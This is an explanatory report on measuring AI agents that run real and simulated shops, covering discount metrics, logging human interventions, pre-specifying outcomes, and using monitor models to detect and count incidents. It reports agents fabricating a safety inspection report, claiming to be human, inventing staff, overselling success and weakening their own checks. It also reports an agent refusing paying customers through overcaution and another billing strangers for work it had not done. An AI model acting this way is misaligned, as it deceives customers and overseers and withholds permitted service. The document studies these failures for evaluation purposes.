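The discount rate depends on what the shop calls its normal price. If all of Claudius's staff customers used their 25% discount, hardly anyone paid full price. An agent could also bring its discount rate to zero by cutting every normal price by a quarter and then refusing discounts. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the margins.

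#### Empty shelves and late orders

Sales records leave out customers who found the shelf empty. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *AutoVend* how much this can matter. They built a simulation from a real vending company's sales records and had five language models each run 20 machines for 180 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, 0.16% by cost, and by the simulation's measure it also set the best prices for the stock it had. But a machine it ran was empty on about a quarter of the days, and it finished fourth of the five in net assets, meaning cash plus unexpired stock. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about three times as much, despite doing worst on the pricing measure.

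A shop can also be unable to sell anything while its shelves are full. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes two visitors from a Boston hospital who tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. An operator should count every product as out of stock for the hours when the agent is offline.

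Mona missed the order deadline of the Stockholm café's main wholesaler five times, according to PYMNTS, which doesn't say how many deadlines there were. Its source was a post that Andon Labs published on 4 May, 16 days after the café opened. If the wholesaler takes an order every weekday, Mona had about ten chances and missed half of them. The café then paid for emergency grocery deliveries. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on a day off. A log of orders won't show the barista's extra work unless someone adds it.

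Mona's ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours would pass this test, since none of them had to be late. The operator would notice the wasted delivery fees only by comparing them with the value of the goods. Similar waste occurred in *AutoVend*, where each visit to restock a machine costs 35 CNY. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff back to one machine a day after their last visit to add four items. The machine had earned 5.14 CNY in between.

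Small shops need to calculate these measures over weeks or months. On a day with fewer than ten purchases, which was most days at the café in November, a single sale below cost pushes the share of such sales above 10%. Monthly totals are steadier and can be more revealing. Schäfer, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that Andon Market sold 800 items for about $25,000 in roughly four months, while model usage cost about $26,000. That is about $31 in revenue and $32.50 in model usage per item, not counting what the shop paid for the item.

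### The phase two ratios

Anthropic reported that after Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Because it didn't report how much each was worth to begin with, readers can't tell whether customers got more or less out of the shop overall.

Let D, G, R and C be the money the shop gave up through discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour. If the average size of each stayed the same, the amounts afterwards were 0.2D, 0.5G, 3R and 2C. The shop gave up more money than before if

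2R + C > 0.8D + 0.5G

Here are two invented shops that both fit Anthropic's ratios:

| | Shop A before | Shop A after | Shop B before | Shop B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $1,000 | $200 | $200 | $40 |
| Items given away | $200 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | $100 | $300 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Store credits | $100 | $200 | $300 | $600 |
| Total | $1,400 | $800 | $1,200 | $2,240 |

Shop A gives up 43% less than before, and shop B gives up 87% more. Claudius handed out many discount codes in phase one, so it looks more like shop A. Anthropic seems less sure, since it wrote that the business may have started to make money despite Seymour.

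Dollar amounts alone wouldn't fully show what refunds and store credits cost the shop. The cost varies, although Anthropic describes them all as revenue the shop gave up entirely. Refunding a customer for an order the shop never placed costs it almost nothing. Refunding a customer who keeps the goods is the same as giving the goods away. A store credit costs the shop only what it paid for the goods, and only once the customer uses the credit. Each refund in the log therefore needs a reason and a note of whether the goods came back.

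A count of refunds is also hard to interpret without the number of sales. If refunds and sales both tripled, the shop was refunding the same share of its sales as before. Anthropic opened new machines during phase two and doesn't say whether its counts are totals or weekly averages.

#### Seymour's approval rate

Claudius made more than 900 requests for leniency, and Seymour approved about 89% of them. Seymour may have been very lenient, but the rate would be reasonable if most of the requests were for people whose orders had gone wrong. Claudius could also have learned which requests would fail and stopped making them, in which case Seymour had more influence than the refusals suggest.

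The refusals give a rough idea of Seymour's direct effect. If the average request was worth $5, a hundred refusals saved the shop about $500. To check the quality of the decisions, Anthropic could have a person judge 50 of the requests without seeing Seymour's answers, then compare the person's decisions with Seymour's. Another copy of the model would be a poor choice for this job, because Seymour and Claudius both ran on it and Anthropic thought they shared many of the same blind spots.

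### Why interventions belong in the log

Some of the worst decisions in these pilots never took effect because a person stopped them. In one case, a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked an office vending agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT's computer science laboratory that proposed a licensing partnership and described its employer as a "B2B services company". Andon Labs reviewed the email and didn't send it.

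The email would probably have caused only embarrassment, but the MacBooks that another agent agreed to sell for $5 each could have ruined the business. Assuming each laptop cost $1,000, the business would have lost $995 on each one, and the loss on about 15 would have equalled the total sales of all seven office machines. Nobody placed the order, so the accounts are the same as if the agent had refused.

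The results of these pilots therefore describe the agent and its supervisors together. This matters less when the results are bad. Andon Labs reported that none of its office agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention", and the agents would presumably have done even worse alone. It matters much more for the profitable weeks in phase two, when Claudius still needed a human's approval to buy anything. Anthropic didn't publish how many purchases that person refused. Claudius deserves most of the credit for the buying if the person refused none, but not if they refused one in five.

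#### Questions, reminders and ignored instructions

Blocked orders are easy to log because the software has to wait for a person, but many interventions are just questions. During a "Happy Hour" at one office machine, the agent agreed to sell nearly everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent turned to Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled orders.

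The dismissal at Andon Market began in a similar way. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the person go only after that. If the log left out Andon Labs' message, Luna would appear to have enforced its policy unprompted.

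Staff can also overrule an agent by ignoring it. Luna wanted no price tags in the shop, so that customers would have to ask by telephone. Schäfer reports that the employees put up tags anyway, though Luna still chose the prices. Luna has also repeatedly asked a clerk to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes. The clerk says he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. The price tags probably affected sales more than most of Luna's own decisions did, so clerks need a quick way to record when they overrule the agent, such as a one-line message at the end of each shift.

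Customers sometimes supervise the AI. In phase two, Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an Anthropic employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Another employee stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The log should record these cases and the person's role, because an ordinary shop can't count on customers to point out its legal mistakes.

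#### Counting them fairly

Fewer interventions per week could mean that the agent has improved, or that its supervisors are checking less. *Physical AI* likewise warns that, with robots, a fall in takeovers is not progress if failures rise. Suppose staff check 200 decisions in one week and correct 12 of them, and a month later check 40 and correct three. Interventions have dropped by 75%, but the share of checked decisions that needed correcting has risen from 6% to 7.5%. Operators should publish both the number of decisions people checked and the number they changed.

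The count can also be too high, because agents ask for help they don't need. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested models in a small simulated workspace and found that, on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, they asked questions the available information already answered. Answering such a question takes up a supervisor's time but doesn't rescue the shop. A log should separate these answers from cases where a person changed the outcome.

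Slow replies from staff can also affect the results. Andon Labs handles refunds by hand, and its staff once took a while to respond when customers asked for their money back. The office's CEO agent treated the delay as a catastrophe and filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks about a "nuclear" payment crisis. A log with the time of each request and reply would show how long the agent had been waiting.

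## Fixing the outcome measures before the shop opens

A shop with good records can calculate dozens of results, and some of them will look good even if the shop is failing. An operator who chooses which ones to report after seeing them all can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Pre-specification prevents this by having the operator write down, before the data exist, which measure will determine whether the pilot succeeded and how to calculate it.

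The operator should date this document and publish it before the shop opens, so that outsiders can check that the plan came first. It needs six things:

- the main outcome, which is the one measure that decides the result
- the formula, including which costs count
- the period, with its first and last day
- the stopping rule, which sets out when the pilot can end early
- any excluded days, such as holidays when the building is closed
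- the result that would count as success

The instruction given to an agent is no substitute for outcome measures fixed in advance. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow an iPhone app "as much as possible". The app grew 8%, from 61 users to 66, and earned no new revenue. The agent's balance fell by 28%, from $350 to $250.50, but the headline gave a loss of $447. The other $347.50 was probably mostly the cost of running the model. Under that instruction, a reader could call the day either a small success or a costly failure.

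### How choosing afterwards distorts the result

Suppose a shop runs for 12 weeks with weekly profits, in dollars, of −60, −45, −80, 10, 25, −30, 15, 40, 20, 35, −70 and −25. Its operator could truthfully report any of these results:

| What the operator reports | Result |
|---|---|
| All 12 weeks | Lost $165 |
| Weeks 7 to 10 | Made $110, with a profit every week |
| Second half compared with the first | Went from losing $180 to making $15 |
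| Profitable weeks | 6 out of 12 |

Only the first row shows whether the shop made money. An operator who believes in the project may honestly think that weeks 7 to 10 are the fairest test, because the early weeks had startup problems and something unusual happened in week 11. Reasons like these are easy to find once the results are known.

Choosing when to stop can distort the result just as much. A shop that is equally likely to gain or lose $50 each week makes nothing on average, and it has a 39% chance of being ahead after 12 weeks. If the operator can end the 12-week pilot early, as soon as the total is positive, the chance of reporting a profit rises to 77%.

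The more measures an operator tracks, the more likely at least one is to improve by luck. Suppose an operator changes the agent's instructions and the change does nothing, but each measure has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement anyway. With ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A shop's measures are related, since a fall in discounts usually raises margins, so the real chance would be lower than 40% but still well above 5%.

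### Evidence from medical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether fixing outcomes in advance changes what researchers report. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in the United States in 2000, requires researchers to declare the main and secondary outcomes of their trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) treats the registry's opening as a natural experiment. It examines large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It includes only trials that cost more than $500,000 a year, because researchers nearly always publish trials of that size, so few unpublished failures could distort the comparison.

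This gave them 55 trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published in 2000 or later had registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. This is the most useful finding for someone running a shop, because it shows how often researchers who had committed to one outcome could have found a flattering result in another.

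There are several rival explanations for the drop from 57% to 8%:

- The later trials could have compared new drugs with effective existing treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo. Kaplan and Irvin found little change, with placebos in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones.
- Drug companies might have had less influence on the later trials. But 23 of the 25 had company money or free medicines, and company influence should produce more positive results anyway.
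- There may have been fewer good new drugs to test. Kaplan and Irvin doubted this, since regulators had already approved the treatments.
- Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. They accepted this as a possible cause.
- The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones.

They concluded that their study could not prove that registration caused the drop. Their tables also show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so most of the 25 were probably already under way when they joined the registry. The trial teams may still have declared their outcomes before anyone knew the results, but the study doesn't cleanly compare trials with and without a plan from the first day.

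Comparing trials from the same years avoids some of these problems. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* covers 486 trials in specialty medical journals. Of the unregistered trials, 31 of 35 (89%) reported a favourable main result, compared with 251 of 390 registered trials (64%). Teams that skip registration may be less careful in other ways, so some of the gap could have causes other than changed outcomes. The gap was narrower, 76% against 64%, when the researchers compared trials whose main outcome could have been changed unnoticed with trials registered in time. They did not count that difference as statistically significant.

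Evidence from acupuncture trials points the other way. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones had a significant main result. The rate was 58% for trials registered in advance and 51% for the rest, though both differences could easily be chance. This might be partly because all 169 trials in this comparison, registered or not, had named a main outcome in their articles.

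These studies make it likely that researchers who can choose their outcomes late report more successes, but they don't show how many more. Registration does little good if it happens late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 63 of 312 registered trials in journals on digestive and liver disease were registered retrospectively. A shop's plan published three weeks after opening has the same weakness, because the operator has already seen three weeks of sales.

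The software for *agent-memory-bench*, a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, will not start a test while the folder with the plan contains changes that haven't been committed to the project's dated record. The developers also have to announce each run in advance and publish the full logs whatever the result. A shop could easily do something similar by switching on its checkout only after the plan is online.

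### Project Vend and Vending-Bench 2

Anthropic described Project Vend as a "free-form experiment". It noted that the two phases weren't completely separate, because it kept changing the agent's set-up throughout. It also switched from net value to profit between its two charts, so readers can't compare them directly.

Anthropic wrote in its phase one report that failure would suggest people can't yet hand the management of a business to AI, and that success would suggest new ways for existing businesses to grow. But it set no threshold for either, so a shop that lost $10 in a month could have been considered a failure or a promising start.

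There is little sign that Anthropic chose its measures to make Claudius look good. It published a chart of a shop losing money, and it admitted in phase two that the business couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The claim that unprofitable weeks largely disappeared during phase two is weaker, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have chosen a different measure if those weeks had continued.

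Judging whether the shop succeeded also requires something to compare it with. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after a year of the office shop, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He gave no figure for how well a human would do. For its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The leading score of $15,514.70 is about a quarter of that.

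Vending-Bench 2 is much closer to a pre-specified trial, because its scoring rule is part of the test. Andon Labs starts each agent with $500 and tells it that only its bank balance after one year will count, so unsold stock is worth nothing. The simulation ends early if the agent can't pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that never sold anything would use up its $500 in 250 days and finish with nothing.

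Even this rule leaves some choices open. Readers of the leaderboard can average the five runs with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, and these can produce different winners. Suppose one model earns $10,000 in four runs and $100 in the fifth, while another earns $6,000 every time. The first model wins on the arithmetic mean, $8,020 to $6,000, but loses on the geometric mean because its one bad run lowers its score to about $3,980. An operator should choose between the two means before running the test.

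The rule also wouldn't suit a real shop that stays open after the trial. Because unsold stock adds nothing to the score, a sensible agent would stop buying near the end and sell everything it had, which would give the shop a good score but leave it with nothing to sell afterwards.

### MMM-Bench, where the winner sold nothing

Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), from Andon Labs, tests the same idea with real money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on Andon Labs' Pion platform. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a system for taking payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could create other agents to help it.

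According to Faisal, the businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. They couldn't contact strangers to advertise. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit per business and published the results on 5 December.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
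|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $697.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

The 15 businesses lost a total of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly.

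Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That may give Astra too much credit, because turning away paying customers doesn't increase profit. At least some of its inactivity looks like excessive caution that happened to score well.

Fable did far more business. It spent about $1,711 (its revenue plus its losses), much of it on advertising. Its best earner was a same-day funeral programme service, which took $338 from two sales but also had the biggest loss of all 15 businesses, at $503. Every sale in the test came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. At the 4% or so typical of a business run by people, the same clicks would have brought in about 26 sales and $1,650, assuming the same average price. Fable would then have almost broken even and beaten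 Astra easily.

The ranking depends heavily on how the businesses would have done with more time. Advertising costs money immediately, while better web pages and returning customers pay off later. A 77-hour test counts Fable's advertising spending but leaves out most of what it might have gained. A 12-week test might have reversed the order, or Fable might have lost money throughout.

#### Was the ranking rule public before the launch?

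Andon Labs introduces the benchmark and its results on the same page, and there is no sign of an earlier post that set out the ranking rule. Even so, Andon Labs probably did not pick the measure to flatter anyone. It describes the goal as making "the most profit in the real world", which makes profit an obvious choice, and an operator looking for an exciting story would hardly have chosen a rule that ranks a model with no sales first.

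An earlier document would still have shown whether Andon Labs always planned to stop after 77 hours, an odd length for a test, and whether it always planned to leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each ran for 72 hours and made no revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on model usage, or roughly $50 and $400 per agent. If the MMM-Bench businesses had similar model bills, adding them would more than double every model's average loss.

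Almost all seven agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. When nothing the agents try makes money, ranking them by profit favours the one that tries least.

#### Adding a minimum number of sales

A daily fee like the one in Vending-Bench 2 would have added the same amount to every business's loss in MMM-Bench, so the ranking wouldn't have changed and Astra would still have come first. Inactive agents do badly in the simulation because the leading models trade at a profit, but none of the 15 real businesses did.

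A minimum-sales condition would have changed the ranking. If Andon Labs had ranked only models with at least one sale, Fable would have come first and Neon second. With a minimum of five sales, only Fable would have been ranked. Astra might have acted differently if it had known about the condition, so nobody can say who would have won.

Anthropic gave two examples of targets that Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent of phase two, could set for Claudius: sell 100 items in a week, and make no sales at a loss. The two fit together well because an agent could meet the first by selling metal cubes below cost and the second by selling nothing. To meet both, it has to find customers who will pay at least what the items cost.

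The condition needs careful wording, because an agent could otherwise meet it with five $1 sales or by sending invoices. One of the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' test, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices, and revenue stayed at zero. Counting only orders that customers have paid for, received and not returned would exclude such invoices.

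Andon Labs could also have required a profit for success. All three models would then have failed, and the order among them would have mattered much less. With five businesses per model, that order isn't very reliable anyway. The averages for Fable and Neon differ by $54, much less than the $408 between Fable's best and worst businesses.

Either condition would have to wait for the next round of the test. Applying one to the December results would mean choosing a rule after seeing who benefits, and any minimum between two and 11 sales would give Fable the only place.

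### Leaving room for surprises

A reasonable objection to this planning is that companies run pilots partly to find out what they failed to foresee, and nobody can write down a measure for something they haven't thought of. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for Project Vend, which produced a variety of situations that simulations don't. In phase two, for example, Claudius was running a vote on a name for its CEO agent and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had become the real CEO, an outcome that no sensible plan would have included a measure for.

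But a plan only commits the operator to reporting certain results. It doesn't stop anyone from reporting other things as well. The usual solution is to have two sections in the report, one with the pre-specified outcomes and one with exploratory findings, which are things the operator noticed in the data without having planned to measure them. The election belongs in the second section. Readers then know that the operator picked it from everything that happened, so it shows that such a mistake is possible but not how common it is. (Estimating how often incidents happen takes a different method, which the next section covers.)

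Researchers can also use exploratory findings to choose the main outcome for the next pilot. Anthropic, for example, judged only afterwards that making Claudius check prices and delivery times had helped. Before a follow-up, it could choose the share of sales below cost as the main outcome, then compare that share between alternating weeks with and without the procedure.

Engineers may also worry that a plan will stop them from improving the agent. A team that changes the agent every few days can still choose its main outcome measure in advance and record the date of each change. The result would describe the whole project, including the engineers' work, so the operator couldn't credit it to one model. A team that wants to know how well a particular model performs will have to keep the set-up unchanged.

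The plan may turn out to be wrong, for example because a supplier closes or the office shuts for two weeks. The operator should then publish a dated amendment that explains the change and says whether anyone had seen the results by then, and keep the original plan online. The operator loses some credibility by changing the plan openly, but much less than by replacing it without telling anyone.

### A sample plan for a 12-week shop

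The plan below is for an invented office snack shop. Model usage and staff time count as expenses because the operator wants to know whether the business could pay for itself. The minimum is 300 sales, or 25 a week, and only items sold above cost count, so the agent can't reach it with giveaways. Unlike in Vending-Bench 2, unsold stock has some value, so the agent has no reason to empty the shelves in the last week.

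| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Date of the plan | The operator publishes it online on 25 January 2027, before the shop opens |
| Shop | One fridge and one shelf in one office, run by one agent with $2,000 in starting cash |
| Main outcome | Total profit over the whole period |
| Formula | Sales − refunds and store credits − cost of goods sold − model usage − staff time at $25 an hour − any other bills |
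| Stock | A person counts it on the first and last day and values each item at its purchase price or selling price, whichever is lower |
| Period | Monday 1 February to Sunday 25 April 2027; refunds up to 9 May count against sales |
| Success | A profit above $0 and at least 300 items sold above cost |
| Other results | Any loss is a failure; a profit with fewer than 300 such items means too little trade to judge |
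| Stopping rule | The pilot ends early if cash falls below $200, which is a failure, or if the shop becomes unsafe or illegal, in which case the operator reports it as unfinished; good results neither shorten nor extend it |
| Excluded days | None for profit; the measure of days out of stock skips days when the building is closed, but includes days when the agent is offline |
| Secondary measures | Profit before model usage and staff time; share of sales below cost; days out of stock; human interventions per week |
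| Changes to the agent | The model and instructions stay the same; the operator may repair faults that stop the shop from working and publishes the date of each repair |
| Unplanned findings | These go in a separate section marked "exploratory" |
| Publication | The operator publishes the results by 17 May 2027, whatever they are |

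## Finding incidents and estimating how often they happen

Some incidents show up in the accounts. For example, the checkout record shows that a cube was sold below cost, even if nobody was looking for it. But when an agent invents a colleague or a safety inspection, the accounts don't change, and the only way to find the incident is to read the agent's messages and reasoning.

### How Andon Labs searched in 2025

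In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs explained how it looked for incidents across its seven machines:

1. Staff read the agents' Slack messages, which included almost every exchange with a customer.
2. Oversight models ran alongside the agents. They read a short window of messages at a time, looked for clear misconduct or obviously harmful content, and reported it immediately. The windows overlapped so that the edge of one wouldn't split a group of related messages.
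3. From time to time, the company exported the agents' history in long, overlapping chunks and asked a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, to look for any sign of misbehaviour. Each chunk was as long as the model could take in.

Andon Labs also tried to get the agents to reveal more. It scheduled a daily message prompting each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. Agents were told that nobody else could see their private notes, but staff and the oversight models read them. The company also told reasoning models to summarize their reasoning, because some would otherwise show only tool calls. It conceded that a more capable model could keep its real motives out of the summary.

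Andon Labs kept the windows short to save money, and it admits that the oversight models therefore often couldn't check whether an agent was telling the truth. For example, if an agent promises a refund on Monday and denies it on Thursday, each message looks normal in its own window, and only someone who sees both would notice the problem.

A monitor that reads a complete conversation can still miss an incident if it doesn't also read the agent's reasoning. Someone at Andon Labs asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent replied with a link, an inspection date and reassuring findings about wiring and fire hazards. In its reasoning, it had noted that it had no file and then decided to make up a link, adding "we cannot guarantee it's real. But it's fine."

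Andon Labs also found it hard to tell deception from error. Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders and usually apologised when someone pointed it out. The company thinks most of these cases were unintentional, because the right information had dropped out of the agent's context window or the agent had not looked it up. The GPT-5 agent's imaginary Amazon script looks more deliberate, since the agent kept defending it under questioning. An operator can avoid judging intent by counting false statements and separately recording whether the agent had the correct information.

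### How reliably models find misbehaviour

A detector can miss real incidents or raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real incidents it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 search transcripts of AI agents taking tests for four kinds of flaw, such as answers left where the agent could find them. The models caught between 17% and 93% of the flaws that human graders identified, depending on the model and the flaw. The researchers had developed their prompts without any customer conversations. When GPT-5.4 read a test in which a simulated customer talks to a shop or airline agent, it mistook ordinary back-and-forth, which also fills a shop's logs, for leaked information.

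Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested how well 22 models detected misbehaviour in 3,010 examples, half of which contained it. Depending on the model, the share missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. They were especially bad at noticing sycophancy, which in this test meant dropping a correct answer because something in the conversation hinted at a wrong one. Asking the models to quote their evidence helped little, perhaps because sycophancy rarely shows in a single sentence. This matters for shops because Andon Labs described all of its agents as very sycophantic.

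Newer models do much better when they know exactly what to look for. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra identified which messages the researchers had planted in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all 1,779 conversations it answered but refused the other 741, which an operator would have to treat as unread. Both models were much worse at predicting whether the agent then acted, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.98 for another method. This is another reason for a shop to check the agent's tool calls.

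The results are also encouraging on real work, which is messier than planted messages. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of agents' real work, automated grading agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. But two of the seven monitors in *The Oversight Gap* (2026) were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making models cite line numbers, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

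#### Why flags are not a count

In the study by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 spotted leaked answers with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. If 20 of a shop's 1,000 conversations contained an incident, a monitor with the same accuracy would find 14 of them and wrongly flag about 157 harmless conversations. An operator who published the share of flagged conversations as the incident rate would report 17% instead of 2%.

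*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to adjust for a model's known error rates. For a shop, the standard correction is:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.171 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ 0.54, or 2%. But the researchers could only place the specificity between 82% and 86%. At 86% the corrected rate would be 5.5%, and at 82% it would be below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that weak judges make corrected estimates unstable in this way.

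It is safer to have a person read all 171 flagged conversations to confirm the 14 real incidents, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the monitor misses. If one of 100 sampled conversations contains an incident, the other 729 unflagged ones probably contain about seven more.

### What a count needs

Confirming an incident requires a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research lab Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions of AI coding agents for two behaviours, one of which was overselling success. A session counted as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was in a better state than the evidence showed, even if a correction came later. By the same rule, selling a laptop for $5 would still count as an incident if the shop agent then cancelled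 the order.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written rules. For every case it rated severe, a second model argued that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether the original judgement should stand. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe cases of the agent weakening the checks on its own work in 1.9%.

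#### Severity

A count that gives a wrong order date the same weight as a fake safety inspection isn't much use. Mohl and colleagues graded flaws from 0 to 3, and their scale would suit a shop with small changes:

| Score | Meaning | Example from the office machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of an incident | The agent quotes the correct price |
| 1 | Possible incident | The agent gives the wrong status for an order, perhaps because it forgot |
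| 2 | Clear incident with little effect | The agent invents a four-person pricing team and supplies their names |
| 3 | Clear incident that causes harm or could have | The agent makes up a safety inspection report |

Actual and notional losses need separate columns, because a notional loss, meaning what a deal would have cost had the shop carried it out, can be far larger than the money lost. During the Happy Hour in which an office agent offered a Cybertruck for $1, it also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs called this a direct loss of $49,000, which is three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines. But the real loss was probably close to nothing, because the agent later cancelled orders from the Happy Hour and a snack shop could never have supplied $49,000 of goods.

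#### Units and exposure

The credit sale and the Cybertruck are two of the eight numbered examples in the safety report, although both come from the same Happy Hour. An operator could count that Happy Hour as one incident, as two, or as one for each order placed at $1. Any of these can work if the operator chooses one before counting. The simplest is probably to count one incident per bad decision and record how many orders each decision affected.

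It is easy to overstate how many sessions gave an agent the chance to cause an incident. Many of the sessions that Transluce studied had no review process, so the agent had no checks to weaken, and including those sessions lowers the rate. Transluce also gives its 1.9% figure as a share of one public dataset in one place and of all 8,600 sessions in another. A shop's rate of unjustified discounts should be a share of the conversations in which somebody asked for a discount.

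One person can also account for much of the count, as a single user did for almost half of Transluce's severe cases of weakened checks. The same could easily happen in an office shop with one persistent prankster, so a report should give the number of customers involved as well as the number of incidents.

### What the August 2025 figures allow

A reader can calculate a few averages from the totals in the safety report (seven machines, over 500 users and over $14,000 in sales), but not how often incidents happened, because Andon Labs didn't report how many it found or how many days the machines ran.

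| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Average sales per machine | About $2,000 |
| Average sales per user | About $28 |
| Attempts to trick the agent | Several per site on most days |
| Total attempts | Unknown without the operating days |
| Share of attempts that worked | Unknown, with no count of attempts or successes |
| Incidents per 100 orders | Unknown, with no count of incidents or orders |

Guessing the missing numbers doesn't help much. Four sites with two attempts each per day would have 480 attempts in 60 days, while seven sites with five each per day would have 4,200 in 120 days. If ten attempts worked, the success rate would be 2.1% under the first guess and 0.24% under the second.

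Dividing the eight examples by the 500 users gives 1.6%, which is a poor estimate of how often incidents happen. There were more than eight incidents and more than 500 users, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The examples also aren't typical. In a post about the report, Andon Labs (2025) wrote that it intended to share "alarming incidents" periodically, so mild ones are less likely to appear.

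Comparing the models is just as risky because Andon Labs didn't publish how long each one ran. Claude Sonnet 4 produced five of the eight examples, gpt-oss-20b two and GPT-5 one. But Claude had been available for 14 weeks when the report came out, and the two OpenAI models for only about three. If each model ran from its release, gpt-oss-20b produced about 0.7 examples a week and Claude about 0.4.

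### One incident, or none

Even when an operator publishes the exposure, a rate estimated from a single incident is very uncertain. For example, Claudius claimed to be human in one incident during the month or so of Project Vend's phase one, which gives an estimate of one such incident a month.

If incidents happen at random at a steady average of r per month, the chance of a month with none is e⁻ʳ, and the chance of a month with exactly one is r × e⁻ʳ. A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make the observed count very surprising:

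- At the low end, even one incident would be a surprise: 1 − e⁻ʳ = 0.025, so r is about 0.03.
- At the high end, so few would be a surprise: e⁻ʳ × (1 + r) = 0.025, so r is about 5.6.

One incident in a month is therefore compatible with anything from one every three years or so to more than one a week. Only a longer record narrows this down:

| Incidents | Months | Average per month | 95% interval per month |
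|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

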